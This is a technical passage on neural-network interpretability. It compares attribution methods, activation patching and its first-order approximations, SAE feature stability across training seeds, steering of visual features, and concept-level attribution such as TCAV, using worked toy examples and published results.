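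The first cause can't apply to the linear probe, because all three methods give exactly the change in the probe's output when a feature moves from its baseline to its actual value. Any mismatch with GPT-2 must therefore come from the probe, the baseline or the measurement. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises the common objection that probes can find information the model never uses. It also defines agreement differently from the measures above, requiring attribution scores to predict the effects of interventions within a set tolerance.

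The experiment therefore shows that methods can agree about a probe without predicting how interventions affect the model whose activations it reads. It doesn't show that IG or SHAP fail on GPT-2. Testing that would require attributing GPT-2's own logit difference, using its later layers in place of the probe. Measuring the interventions' effect on the probe as well would separate errors in the attribution from errors in the probe.

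### When every measure shares a confound

Even agreement with ablation can mislead. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the same language-model activations with different random seeds and checked whether the most important features in one run reappeared in another. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some direction in the other run.

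Many language models produce extremely large activations in a few dimensions at a few tokens. In the middle layers of the models tested, a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance. Many different combinations of SAE features can reconstruct this direction, so each run produces a different combination.

Suppose two features lie 80° from a signal's direction, on opposite sides of it. When they are added in equal amounts, their sideways parts cancel and they rebuild the signal exactly. If the signal has length 1, removing both features gives a squared error of 1. Removing only one gives a larger squared error, $1/(4\cos^2 80°) \approx 8.3$, because the other's sideways part is no longer cancelled. Ablating one feature at a time therefore ranks each as very important, although the pair is just one of many ways to rebuild the same signal.

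The table gives the percentage of features that reappeared in another run, for the whole dictionary and for the top 50 on each importance measure.

| Model | Whole dictionary | Ablation to zero | Ablation to the mean | Gradient × activation | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
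| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 45.5 | 34.0 |

In the first three models, the features ranked highest by each of the four measures tend not to reappear. In Gemma, the top features by ablation mostly do reappear, but the top features by the gradient-based measures still reappear less often than features in the dictionary as a whole. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, the share of top features that reappeared on GPT-2 rose to 72–84% on every measure.

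A different intervention partly avoids the problem. Delisle and Tan left inactive features at zero and replaced each active feature's value with another of its nonzero values. The two methods then shared 83% of their top 50 features on GPT-2, but only 27.5% on Pythia-1.4B. When the replacement value could also be zero, the overlap on GPT-2 fell back to 4%.

These figures don't measure how much the four top-50 lists overlap within a single run. The ablation effects are real, since removing those features damages the model when it runs through that SAE, but they largely reflect a property of the SAE. The top 50 features also did poorly in a practical test. Delisle and Tan tried to switch Pythia-1.4B's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five features from the list, and succeeded in 0% of cases. After they dropped features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, the success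 rate was 32%.

It is unclear how much this affects Xie and Al-Moubayed's results. Their SAE belongs to a family that first rescales each token's activations, and Delisle and Tan found that this rescaling greatly reduces the distortion in reconstruction scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed did not test whether their SAE's top features reappear across runs.

### Agreement as evidence

Agreement between two methods supports a ranking because methods that err independently are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose a ranking has a 50% chance of being correct, and a second method would match a correct ranking 90% of the time. If the second method would match a wrong ranking only 10% of the time, agreement raises the chance that the ranking is correct to 90%. If the methods share most of their calculation and the second would match a wrong ranking 80% of the time, agreement raises that chance only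 to 53%. IG and gradient × activation, computed from the same baseline, are closer to the second case.

Neely and colleagues object to a stronger use of agreement, as a measure of whether a method is correct. Several papers had judged explanations based on a language model's attention weights by how well they correlated with established attribution methods, but Neely and colleagues note that nobody had shown the established methods to be right. There may also be more than one faithful ranking of the input words. If two words together create a contradiction, it is unclear which should come first, and two methods can reasonably rank them differently. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop grading methods by agreement unless they know the correct ranking.

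The objection to grading methods by their agreement is convincing, but agreement still has practical uses. If a fast method gives the same ranking as a slow one on a sample of inputs, the fast one can replace it for similar inputs. Low agreement is also useful because it shows that two methods aren't interchangeable, even if they estimate the same quantity. Neely and colleagues found an average τ of only 0.28 between two methods that both estimate Shapley values.

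Agreement also depends on the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between methods as something training can control. If training can raise agreement, a high correlation may reflect how simple the model is near that input more than whether the methods are right. Krishna and colleagues also found that disagreement on a neural network was similar to or stronger than on logistic regression. In 86% of answers about how to resolve a disagreement, their users relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

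Faithfulness scores can't always settle the matter either. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these scores are sufficiency, which measures how well the selected parts preserve the output on their own, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output falls without them.

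Suppose a review contains "superb", "excellent" and "moving". A model adds 0.6 if at least one of the first two words is present and 0.3 if "moving" is present, so the full score is 0.9. Keeping only "superb" preserves 0.6, while keeping only "moving" preserves 0.3, so "superb" is the better explanation on sufficiency. But deleting "superb" changes nothing, because "excellent" is still there, while deleting "moving" lowers the score by 0.3, so "moving" is the better explanation on comprehensiveness.

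Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores depends on what the explanation claims about the model and how people will use the explanation. Redundant units in a hidden layer raise the same problem as redundant words. Sufficiency suits the claim that a unit can produce the output by itself, and comprehensiveness suits the claim that the model needs the unit.

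## Checking attributions by changing hidden activations

Researchers can check an attribution by changing a hidden activation, rerunning the later layers and measuring how much the target changes. This measurement uses no attribution formula, so researchers can use it to test any attribution method. The result still depends on the replacement value and on how many activations they change at once.

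### Ablation, patching and steering

Every intervention here starts by running the model on an input and recording the hidden activations $h$ and the target $F(h)$. It then adds an edit $\Delta$ to $h$ and runs the later layers on the result. The effect of the edit is the change in the target, $F(h + \Delta) - F(h)$.

| Intervention | Edit | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $-h_i$ | Switching the unit off |
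| Mean ablation | $\bar{h}_i - h_i$ | Replacing the unit's value on this input with its average |
| Activation patching | $h_i(x') - h_i(x)$ | Giving the unit its value from another input $x'$ |
| Steering | $\varepsilon d$ | Moving the whole layer a distance $\varepsilon$ along a direction $d$ |

If a unit's activation is 5, its average is 4 and its value on the other input is 1, the first three edits change the activation by −5, −1 and −4.

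Activation patching can isolate one difference between two inputs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) took a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for its country, and replaced activations with those from the same prompt about Beijing. If the model becomes less likely to answer "Spain", the patched unit was necessary for that answer. Patching a Barcelona activation into the Beijing prompt tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore the answer "Spain".

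Ablating an SAE feature with activation $z_j$ and direction $d_j$ means subtracting $z_j d_j$ from the layer's activations. This leaves the rest unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

All these interventions take a lot of compute, because each unit needs its own run. Kramár and colleagues count about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

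### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a first-order estimate:

$$F(h + \Delta) - F(h) \approx \Delta \cdot \nabla F(h)$$

Two forward passes supply the activations on both inputs, and one backward pass supplies the gradient for every unit at once.

For zero ablation, $\Delta = -h$, so the estimate is gradient × activation with the sign reversed. This is why gradient × activation predicted single ablations so well in Dhamdhere and colleagues' tests. For mean ablation and patching, the estimate is the gradient times the activation's difference from a baseline (the replacement value), again with the sign reversed.

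### Two units that back each other up

Consider two hidden units that feed a saturated output:

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - h_1 - h_2), \qquad h = (1, 1)$$

The value entering the ReLU is −1, so $y = 1$ and both gradients are 0. If we ablate either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone, the value entering the ReLU rises to 0 and $y$ is still 1. If we ablate both, the ReLU gives 1 and $y$ falls to 0.

For IG from zero, the path runs through $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Each gradient is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that, so each unit gets 0.5.

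| Calculation | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in $y$ when one unit is ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IG from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rise in $y$ when one unit is restored after ablating both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All four rows are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient and the single ablation show that the model can do without either unit, but not that it needs at least one of them. IG divides the units' joint effect, which is 1, between them. Restoring one unit shows that either is enough by itself. A researcher who used single ablations to grade IG here would mark it wrong because single ablations don't measure the joint effect.

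The gradient doesn't always agree with a single ablation. In the earlier saturation example, which has only one input, the gradient is also 0, but setting the input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. A zero gradient therefore matches the effect of a single ablation in only one of the two networks, and the gradient alone isn't enough to tell which.

Finding backups requires changing several units together. One of Kramár and colleagues' comparison methods patches random subsets of units, then subtracts the average effect of the subsets that exclude a given unit from the average effect of those that include it. If each unit in the example is in half the subsets, ablating $h_1$ lowers $y$ by 0.5 on average. Kramár and colleagues treat this as a bias because they want the effect of each unit alone, but it is useful for finding backups. Trained models do have backups, and Kramár and colleagues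 cite evidence that later components can compensate for a patched one.

### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Researchers soon found large errors in attribution patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored edges (connections between two components) and compared the estimates with exact patching. The fit was weak ($R^2$ = 0.27), and the best-fit line had a slope of 0.53, which the paper takes to mean that the estimates were about twice the true effects. Random errors in the estimates would also flatten the line, so the slope may exaggerate the bias. But the paper also examined one badly overestimated edge and found that the target changed more slowly as the edge's activation moved toward the replacement value.

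Kramár and colleagues identified two ways attribution patching misses important components, one of which is saturated attention. An attention head moves information between tokens. It compares a query vector with each token's key vector to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that set how much the head draws from each token. When only one key changes, that token's weight is a sigmoid of its score.

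Suppose a patch moves the score from 6 to −6. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of about −1. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so the gradient estimates a change of $-12 \times 0.0025 = -0.03$. Kramár and colleagues' fix computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

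The other kind of miss comes from cancellation, when a unit's direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other. A unit might raise the target by 1 directly and lower it by 0.9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.01. GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, computing an estimate each time, and averaging the estimates' absolute values. It needs one additional backward pass per layer.

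AtP\* combines both repairs. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find the most important components and confirm them by exact patching. Even plain attribution patching beat patching in random order and the methods that patch groups of components. AtP\* also found components that the plain version ranked far too low. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt.

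The test evaluated rankings, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are. Kramár and colleagues also advise ordinary patching for whole layers, where a larger edit is likely to have a less linear effect.

### Averaging the gradient or changing the backward pass

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average of gradients at several points between the two inputs. It moves all activations together, so one set of passes is enough to score every edge. In the two-unit example, moving both units together gives each a score of 0.5. This avoids the zero-gradient problem, but the score now measures a unit's share of the joint effect rather than the effect of changing that unit alone.

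A slower version moves one component at a time and keeps the rest fixed. By completeness, each component's score approaches the exact effect of patching it as the number of steps grows. This effect is 0 in the example.

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching (RelP), which keeps the single backward pass but multiplies the activation difference by a coefficient from LRP instead of the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the method as a replacement model with the same forward pass and a modified backward pass. The backward pass treats attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants, and halves the gradient where a layer multiplies two values together.

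The halving stops gradient × activation from double counting the product $u_1 u_2$. If one unit feeds both factors, its halved score equals the effect of ablating it.

Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on eight language models and 100 prompt pairs. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with the right name. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP was also much closer to exact patching on the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs, where normalisation makes ordinary gradients unreliable.

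The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Freezing the attention weights may be part of the reason, because attribution then can't pass back through queries and keys. A component that works by changing where a later head attends therefore receives no attribution for that effect. AtP\* instead recomputes the attention weights.

RelP doesn't fix every zero gradient either. When a ReLU is off, its LRP coefficient is also 0, so RelP assigns an attribution of 0 to both units in the example.

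Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to pick small sets of SAE features that account for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These sets preserved the model's behaviour about as well as sets chosen by IG with 10 steps, using a fraction of the compute. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

### The latest comparisons

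Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives:

$$F(h + \Delta) - F(h) \approx \Delta \cdot \nabla F + \tfrac{1}{2} \Delta^\top H \Delta$$

For $y = h^2$ at $h = 1$ and $\Delta = -1$, the gradient estimate is −2 and the new term adds 1, which gives the true effect of −1. If the edit is too large for a single correction, one can split it into steps and correct each one.

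The relevant curvature is that of the whole network after the patched component. In three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections that account only for the nearest nonlinearity can therefore miss most of the error.

The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Here, IG moves one head at a time. GIM changes how gradients pass through attention and normalisation.

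| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | IG, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run | 30.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Not run | 89.5 |

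Five corrections and IG nearly remove the error on some tasks. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and makes the estimate worse. GIM was worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but it was designed for a different goal, finding faithful sets of edges.

On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, IG along a head's own path and repeated corrections agree to within 0.1 points, but both have an error of about 41%. This is odd because both should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller. Since they agree so closely, both have probably converged, and the remaining error probably comes from something other than curvature along the path.

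Another problem is that the correction takes two backward passes per head, while patching a head exactly takes one forward pass. There seems to be little reason to estimate a single head's effect when measuring it takes less computation. The correction is more useful for diagnosis, because it shows which kind of error attribution patching makes. In GPT-2, for example, one head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

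Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the compute for exact patches instead. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. If the sampled errors are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20, every unchecked estimate goes up by 0.03. They use the remaining compute to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates.

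On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same amount of time to check only the largest estimates. A related method estimates each component's typical error from earlier prompts of the same task. For average effects on factual recall, it reduced the error of attribution patching by 75–79% without exact patches on the new prompts. The earlier measurements take extra computation, which the method makes up for after a few thousand prompts.

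Like the other repairs aimed at single components, this one would ideally give 0 and 0 in the two-unit example. Zhang, Zheng and Wang note that even when single effects are accurate, changing a set of components together may not work as expected. Joint edits add terms for each pair of components, which a list of single effects omits.

### What ordinary prompts leave open

Researchers often choose SAE features that are active when a behaviour occurs, then use them for steering or ablation. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that observed activations and outputs generally do not determine what an intervention will do.

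Suppose two hidden units have the same value on every ordinary prompt. The later layers might compute $y = h_2$, $y = h_1$ or $y = 3h_1 - 2h_2$. All three give the same output on every ordinary prompt, so no correlation, statistical test or probe on those prompts can distinguish them. An intervention can, because adding 1 to $h_1$ while holding $h_2$ fixed changes $y$ by 0, 1 or 3, respectively.

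The proof extends this to any edit whose average falls outside the directions in which the observed activations vary. For such edits, an unrestricted first-order effect could have any size and either sign. In Guo and colleagues' test data, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. This result partly reflects small groups, since each had at most eleven prompts, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions. More prompts would cover more directions, but not necessarily the one a researcher wants to edit.

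Researchers with access to the model can get the missing information from the gradient. Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe that regresses the output on a feature's activation at the last token. They then use the gradient to split the gap between the probe's prediction and the first-order effect into three terms.

| Term | Where the gap comes from |
|---|---|
| Stein residual | The output curves, so the slope fitted across prompts differs from the model's average local slope. |
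| Omitted-variable term | The feature normally changes together with other activations that the intervention leaves alone, or the intervention changes tokens that the probe doesn't read. |
| Edit–gradient covariance | The intervention makes its largest edits on prompts where the model is unusually sensitive or insensitive. |

In the two-unit case with $y = h_2$, a probe on $h_1$ predicts a change of 1, but the true change is 0. The error comes entirely from omitting $h_2$ from the probe.

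As an example of the covariance term, suppose a feature is active on one prompt in ten, with activation 10, and the gradient is 1 on that prompt and 0 on the rest. Ablating the feature changes the output by −10 on that prompt, or −1 on average across all ten. Multiplying the average edit of −1 by the average gradient of 0.1 gives −0.1, and the covariance is the remaining −0.9. The covariance is zero for steering that applies the same edit to every prompt.

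Guo and colleagues tested four language models on eleven tasks, including factual recall, antonyms and arithmetic. The table compares the size of the first-order effect with the probe's coefficient and gives the share of single-feature ablations in which each prediction had the right sign.

| Model | First-order effect as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe |
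|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe scored below the 50% expected from guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted little or no change for about a third of the features chosen by a statistical importance test, although their first-order effects were not negligible. Almost none of these features were ever active at the last token, the only one the probe reads. A probe that read every token would avoid this failure, but the probes Guo and colleagues tried on averages over tokens still overstated the effects overall.

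The gradient's success on ablation is more informative than its success on steering. For small steering steps, the median ratio between the measured and estimated effects was within 0.1% of 1, but a gradient gives the effect of a small step almost by definition. Larger steps are a harder test. When the step matched a feature's largest observed activation, the estimate still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that size, the measured effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate.

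The choice of score also changes which features researchers pick. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features per task and ablated them together on new prompts. On every model and task, sets chosen by first-order effect moved the output more than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. They also moved it more on average than sets chosen by the statistical importance test in three of the four models.

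These results also help explain why attributions computed on a probe predicted interventions on GPT-2 so weakly in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study.

### Activations the model never meets

A common objection to ablation is that it puts the model in a state that no input produces. For example, if two units always have the same value, setting only one to zero creates a combination that never occurs. Training may not have shaped the model's output for that combination. A large effect could then mean that the unit matters, or only that the model handles the unfamiliar state badly.

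Kramár and colleagues define their interventions to exclude zero and mean ablation, because the replacement values may never occur on real inputs. Patching only partly solves this problem. Each patched value comes from a real input, but its combination with the other activations may still be new. For example, taking $h_1$ from one prompt and $h_2$ from another can give two otherwise equal units different values, as ablation can.

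*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* responds by including the permitted interventions in its definition of faithfulness. A faithful attribution must predict the effects of interventions, and those interventions must be ones that the model has trained on or that its training has explicitly regularised for. The paper calls the second condition validity.

The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked tokens, so replacing a token with the mask gives it a kind of input it was trained on. An edit to a concept inside the model is valid only if it keeps the activation within the observed range or uses a value sampled during training. A layer before the output adds up the contributions of the concepts and a remainder, so removing one contribution there changes the output score by exactly the amount of that contribution.

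This is a good answer for models built this way, but most aren't. Validity also doesn't guarantee that a concept's label is right. The paper gives the example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. Its attribution can perfectly predict the effects of interventions even though its name is misleading.

For an ordinary model, how much the objection matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. It matters more for explaining how the model normally produces an answer than for steering, where the researcher needs to know what the intervention does however unusual the resulting activations are. Patching from a closely matched input and keeping features within their usual range reduce the risk. It also helps to repeat the test with a different replacement value, since a unit whose importance depends heavily on the replacement hasn't been shown to matter in normal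 use.

### Ablating and steering visual features

An ablation effect measured with an SAE may also be specific to one training run of the SAE rather than a property of the model. Delisle and Tan found that the most important SAE features in language models often do not reappear in another run. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) examined both feature directions and ablation effects in the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP.

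Li trained five SAEs from different random seeds on the same layer and matched their features by direction. Li ablated a feature and recorded the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output, then restored it, ablated its match in another SAE and recorded the change $\delta'$. The error, with both sums running over a set of images, is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

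A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a match barely passes if ablating it has an effect in the same direction but half the size.

| Layer | SAE features | Active features per image token | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

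No pair passed when Li matched features with an SAE whose directions had stayed random, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. Matched features therefore share effects far more often than chance would predict. A smaller share of pairs pass in settings with more active features, but the three settings also differ in encoder, layer or dictionary size, so we can't tell which difference is responsible.

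Two features can point the same way and still be active in different parts of an image, so Li also compares what the features add to the layer. This second error is $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where $r$ is the ratio of the features' overall strengths, $c$ is the cosine between their directions, and $\rho$ is the cosine between their activations across image tokens. With $r = 1$, $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the error is 0.29, which is too large to pass even though the directions are close.

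With the same limit of 0.25, this comparison, which uses less computation than the full test, mispredicted the full test's outcome for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first test images. One wrong prediction persisted on a separate set of images. The two features in that pair added almost the same thing to the layer, but the later layers turned the small difference into a large one.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use steering to find out what a visual feature means. Images that strongly activate a feature can share several properties. One feature, for instance, was active on pale tail feathers, but the images also shared a pose. They scaled the feature's activation up or down, added only the resulting change to the original activations, and used a decoder to turn the edited activations back into an image. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter.

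They tested the steered images as explanations by asking GPT-5.6-Terra which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. Adding the steered images to examples of high and low activation improved accuracy in seven of eight settings, by less than 2 percentage points in each. In the eighth, DINOv3 on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%.

Steering doesn't always move the feature as intended. Gu and colleagues found that the monitored feature changed in the right direction in 64.4% of cases for features of image patches and 87.0% for features of the token that summarises the whole image. A failure could come from the feature, the SAE or the image decoder, and these figures don't show which.

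For the whole-image features, Gu and colleagues compared two steering directions. The first was the gradient of the feature with respect to the patches. The second combined the directions of patch features that gradient × activation identified as both present and influential. With the gradient, the decoded image collapsed once the edit exceeded about 1% of the size of the patch activations. With the combined directions, the feature kept rising for edits of up to about 20%. The gradient gives the fastest increase for a tiny step, but a larger step in that direction can quickly produce activations that the encoder and decoder can't handle.

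## Explaining a class and explaining a learned concept

A network that labels a photograph "zebra" may first compute a concept such as stripes. Someone studying the prediction might ask what raised the "zebra" score, how much the stripes concept raised it, or what in the photograph activated the stripes concept. Each question needs its own target, and a correct answer to one can be wrong for another.

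| Question | Target | What receives the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| What raises the class score? | The class's logit, or its logit minus another class's | Pixels, tokens or hidden activations |
| How much does a concept raise the class score? | The class's logit as a function of the concept's strength | The concept |
| What in the input raises the concept? | The concept's strength, which can be a unit's activation, a projection onto a direction or a similarity to it | Pixels, tokens or earlier activations |

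### A network with one concept

Take two inputs, a concept $c$ and a class score $y$:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 2c + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

The input $x_1$ strengthens the concept and $x_2$ weakens it, but $x_2$ also raises the class score directly. At $x = (2, 1)$, the concept has strength 1 and the class score is 3. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $c$ is 2, so the concept contributes $2 \times 1 = 2$ to the class score.

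| Target | Gradient | Gradient × input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept, $c$ | (1, −1) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| The class through the concept, $2c$ | (2, −2) | (4, −2) | 2 |
| The class, $y$ | (2, −1) | (4, −1) | 3 |

The two class rows differ because the direct route adds 1 to the attribution of $x_2$. If that route had a weight of 5, $x_2$ would get +3 for the class but still −1 for the concept. A reader who took the class map as a map of the concept would get the sign of $x_2$'s attribution wrong.

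### When the concept is off

At $x = (1, 2)$, the value entering the concept's ReLU is −1, so $c = 0$ and its gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero along IG's path $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$ from a baseline of zero, because $x_1 - x_2$ is negative there. Both methods therefore give (0, 0) for the concept.

Occlusion detects the inhibition only when the concept is the target. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises $c$ from 0 to 1, so $x_2$ gets a score of −1. The same edit lowers the class score $y$ by 2 through the direct route and raises it by 2 through the concept. The class score therefore stays at 2, and $x_2$ gets a score of 0 when the class is the target.

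Explaining the value before the ReLU, $x_1 - x_2$, also reveals the inhibition. Gradient × input then gives (1, −2). These scores correctly describe what keeps the concept off, but multiplying them by 2 does not give the concept's contribution to the class, because a concept that is off contributes nothing to $y$ here.

### Comparing a class with its rivals

Evidence that raises one class's logit can raise other logits just as much. Suppose fur adds 3 to both the "lynx" and "cougar" logits, and tufted ears add 2 to "lynx" alone. An attribution for the "lynx" logit gives fur 3 and ears 2. An attribution for the "lynx" logit minus the "cougar" logit gives fur 0 and ears 2. The second attribution explains why the network scored "lynx" above "cougar", but it leaves out the shared evidence that the animal is a cat.

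Probabilities also compare classes. If $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $y_k$ is the logit of class $k$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial u_i} = p_c \Big( \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial u_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial u_i} \Big)$$

With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p_c$ is $p_c(1 - p_c)$ times the gradient of the difference in logits. When $p_c$ is 0.999, that factor is about 0.001, so the gradient of the probability nearly vanishes. The difference in logits still compares the two classes, and its gradient isn't shrunk by this factor.

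The better target may depend on the method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests attributions on models with planted trigger patterns. It chose probabilities for Grad-CAM and related methods, and logits for gradient and integration methods. The gap between the two targets shrank as the number of classes grew.

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which they revised in 2026, argue that explaining a single logit is a main reason why attribution maps look unspecific. They let classes compete for each pixel instead. The paper's first version, *Now you see me!* (2025), sets out the procedure. It computes an attribution map $H_k$ for every class in a chosen set $K$, then applies a softmax across the classes at each pixel:

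$$M_c = \frac{e^{H_c / t}}{\sum_{k \in K} e^{H_k / t}}, \qquad t = 0.1$$

The final map is $H_c M_c$ wherever $M_c$ exceeds $1/|K|$ by more than 0.01, and zero elsewhere.

If two classes both have an attribution of 0.5 at a pixel, each gets a share of 0.5, which is the chance level, so the pixel disappears from both maps. With attributions of 0.5 and 0.3, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12, so the pixel stays only in the first class's map. If the set also includes a third class with an attribution of 0, two classes at 0.5 get shares of 0.498 each. This is above the new chance level of 0.333, so the pixel stays in both their maps, whereas subtracting one map from the other would have removed it. A pixel's relevance to a class therefore depends on which other classes are in the set.

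The table shows results before and after adding the competition. Localisation is the score from the grid pointing game, and insertion is a variant of the usual insertion score. ViT is a transformer for images.

| Method | Localisation, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
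| IG | 0.42 → 0.58 | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.55 |
| Gradient × input | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.51 |

The gains in localisation are large, but the grid test suits this method unusually well. Walter and colleagues used the four classes in the grid as the comparison set, so the method was given exactly the objects it had to tell apart. For ordinary images, where no such list is available, they suggest comparing the most probable classes with the least probable one.

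Insertion scores barely moved on ResNet50 and sometimes fell on ViT. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the insertion score rewarding maps that highlight the whole object, while competition keeps only what distinguishes it, such as the handle that separates a coffee mug from a beer glass. This is plausible, and it would mean that the two maps show different things. The revised version extends the tests to 18 attribution methods and seven architectures, with improvements of up to a factor of two. However, the resulting maps are not complete, because the softmax and the threshold both discard part of the score.

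### How much a concept raises a class

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how a class score responds to a concept over many images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, take the direction $v$ that a linear classifier finds for the concept in a hidden layer. For each image, they compute how fast the class's logit $F$ rises when the activations $h$ move along that direction:

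$$S(x) = \nabla F(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is positive, regardless of its size. If four zebra photographs have sensitivities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −5, the score is 0.75, even though the average sensitivity is about −1.2. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that includes the size.

TCAV measures sensitivity, so a high score doesn't show that the concept was present. In the small network, increasing $c$ by 1 always adds 2 to $y$. The TCAV score for $c$ is therefore 1, even on a set of inputs where $c$ is always 0 and contributes nothing.

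The score also becomes uninformative at the end of a network. If only a linear function follows the source layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so $S$ has the same sign for all of them. Each concept direction then scores exactly 0 or 1, and values in between can only come from averaging over several directions.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues retrain the linear classifier, typically 500 times, each time with a different random set of counterexamples. They keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. The test removed a spurious result in which "dotted" seemed to matter for zebras. With hundreds of runs, though, even a small difference from 0.5 can be statistically significant, so a concept can pass the test without being important.

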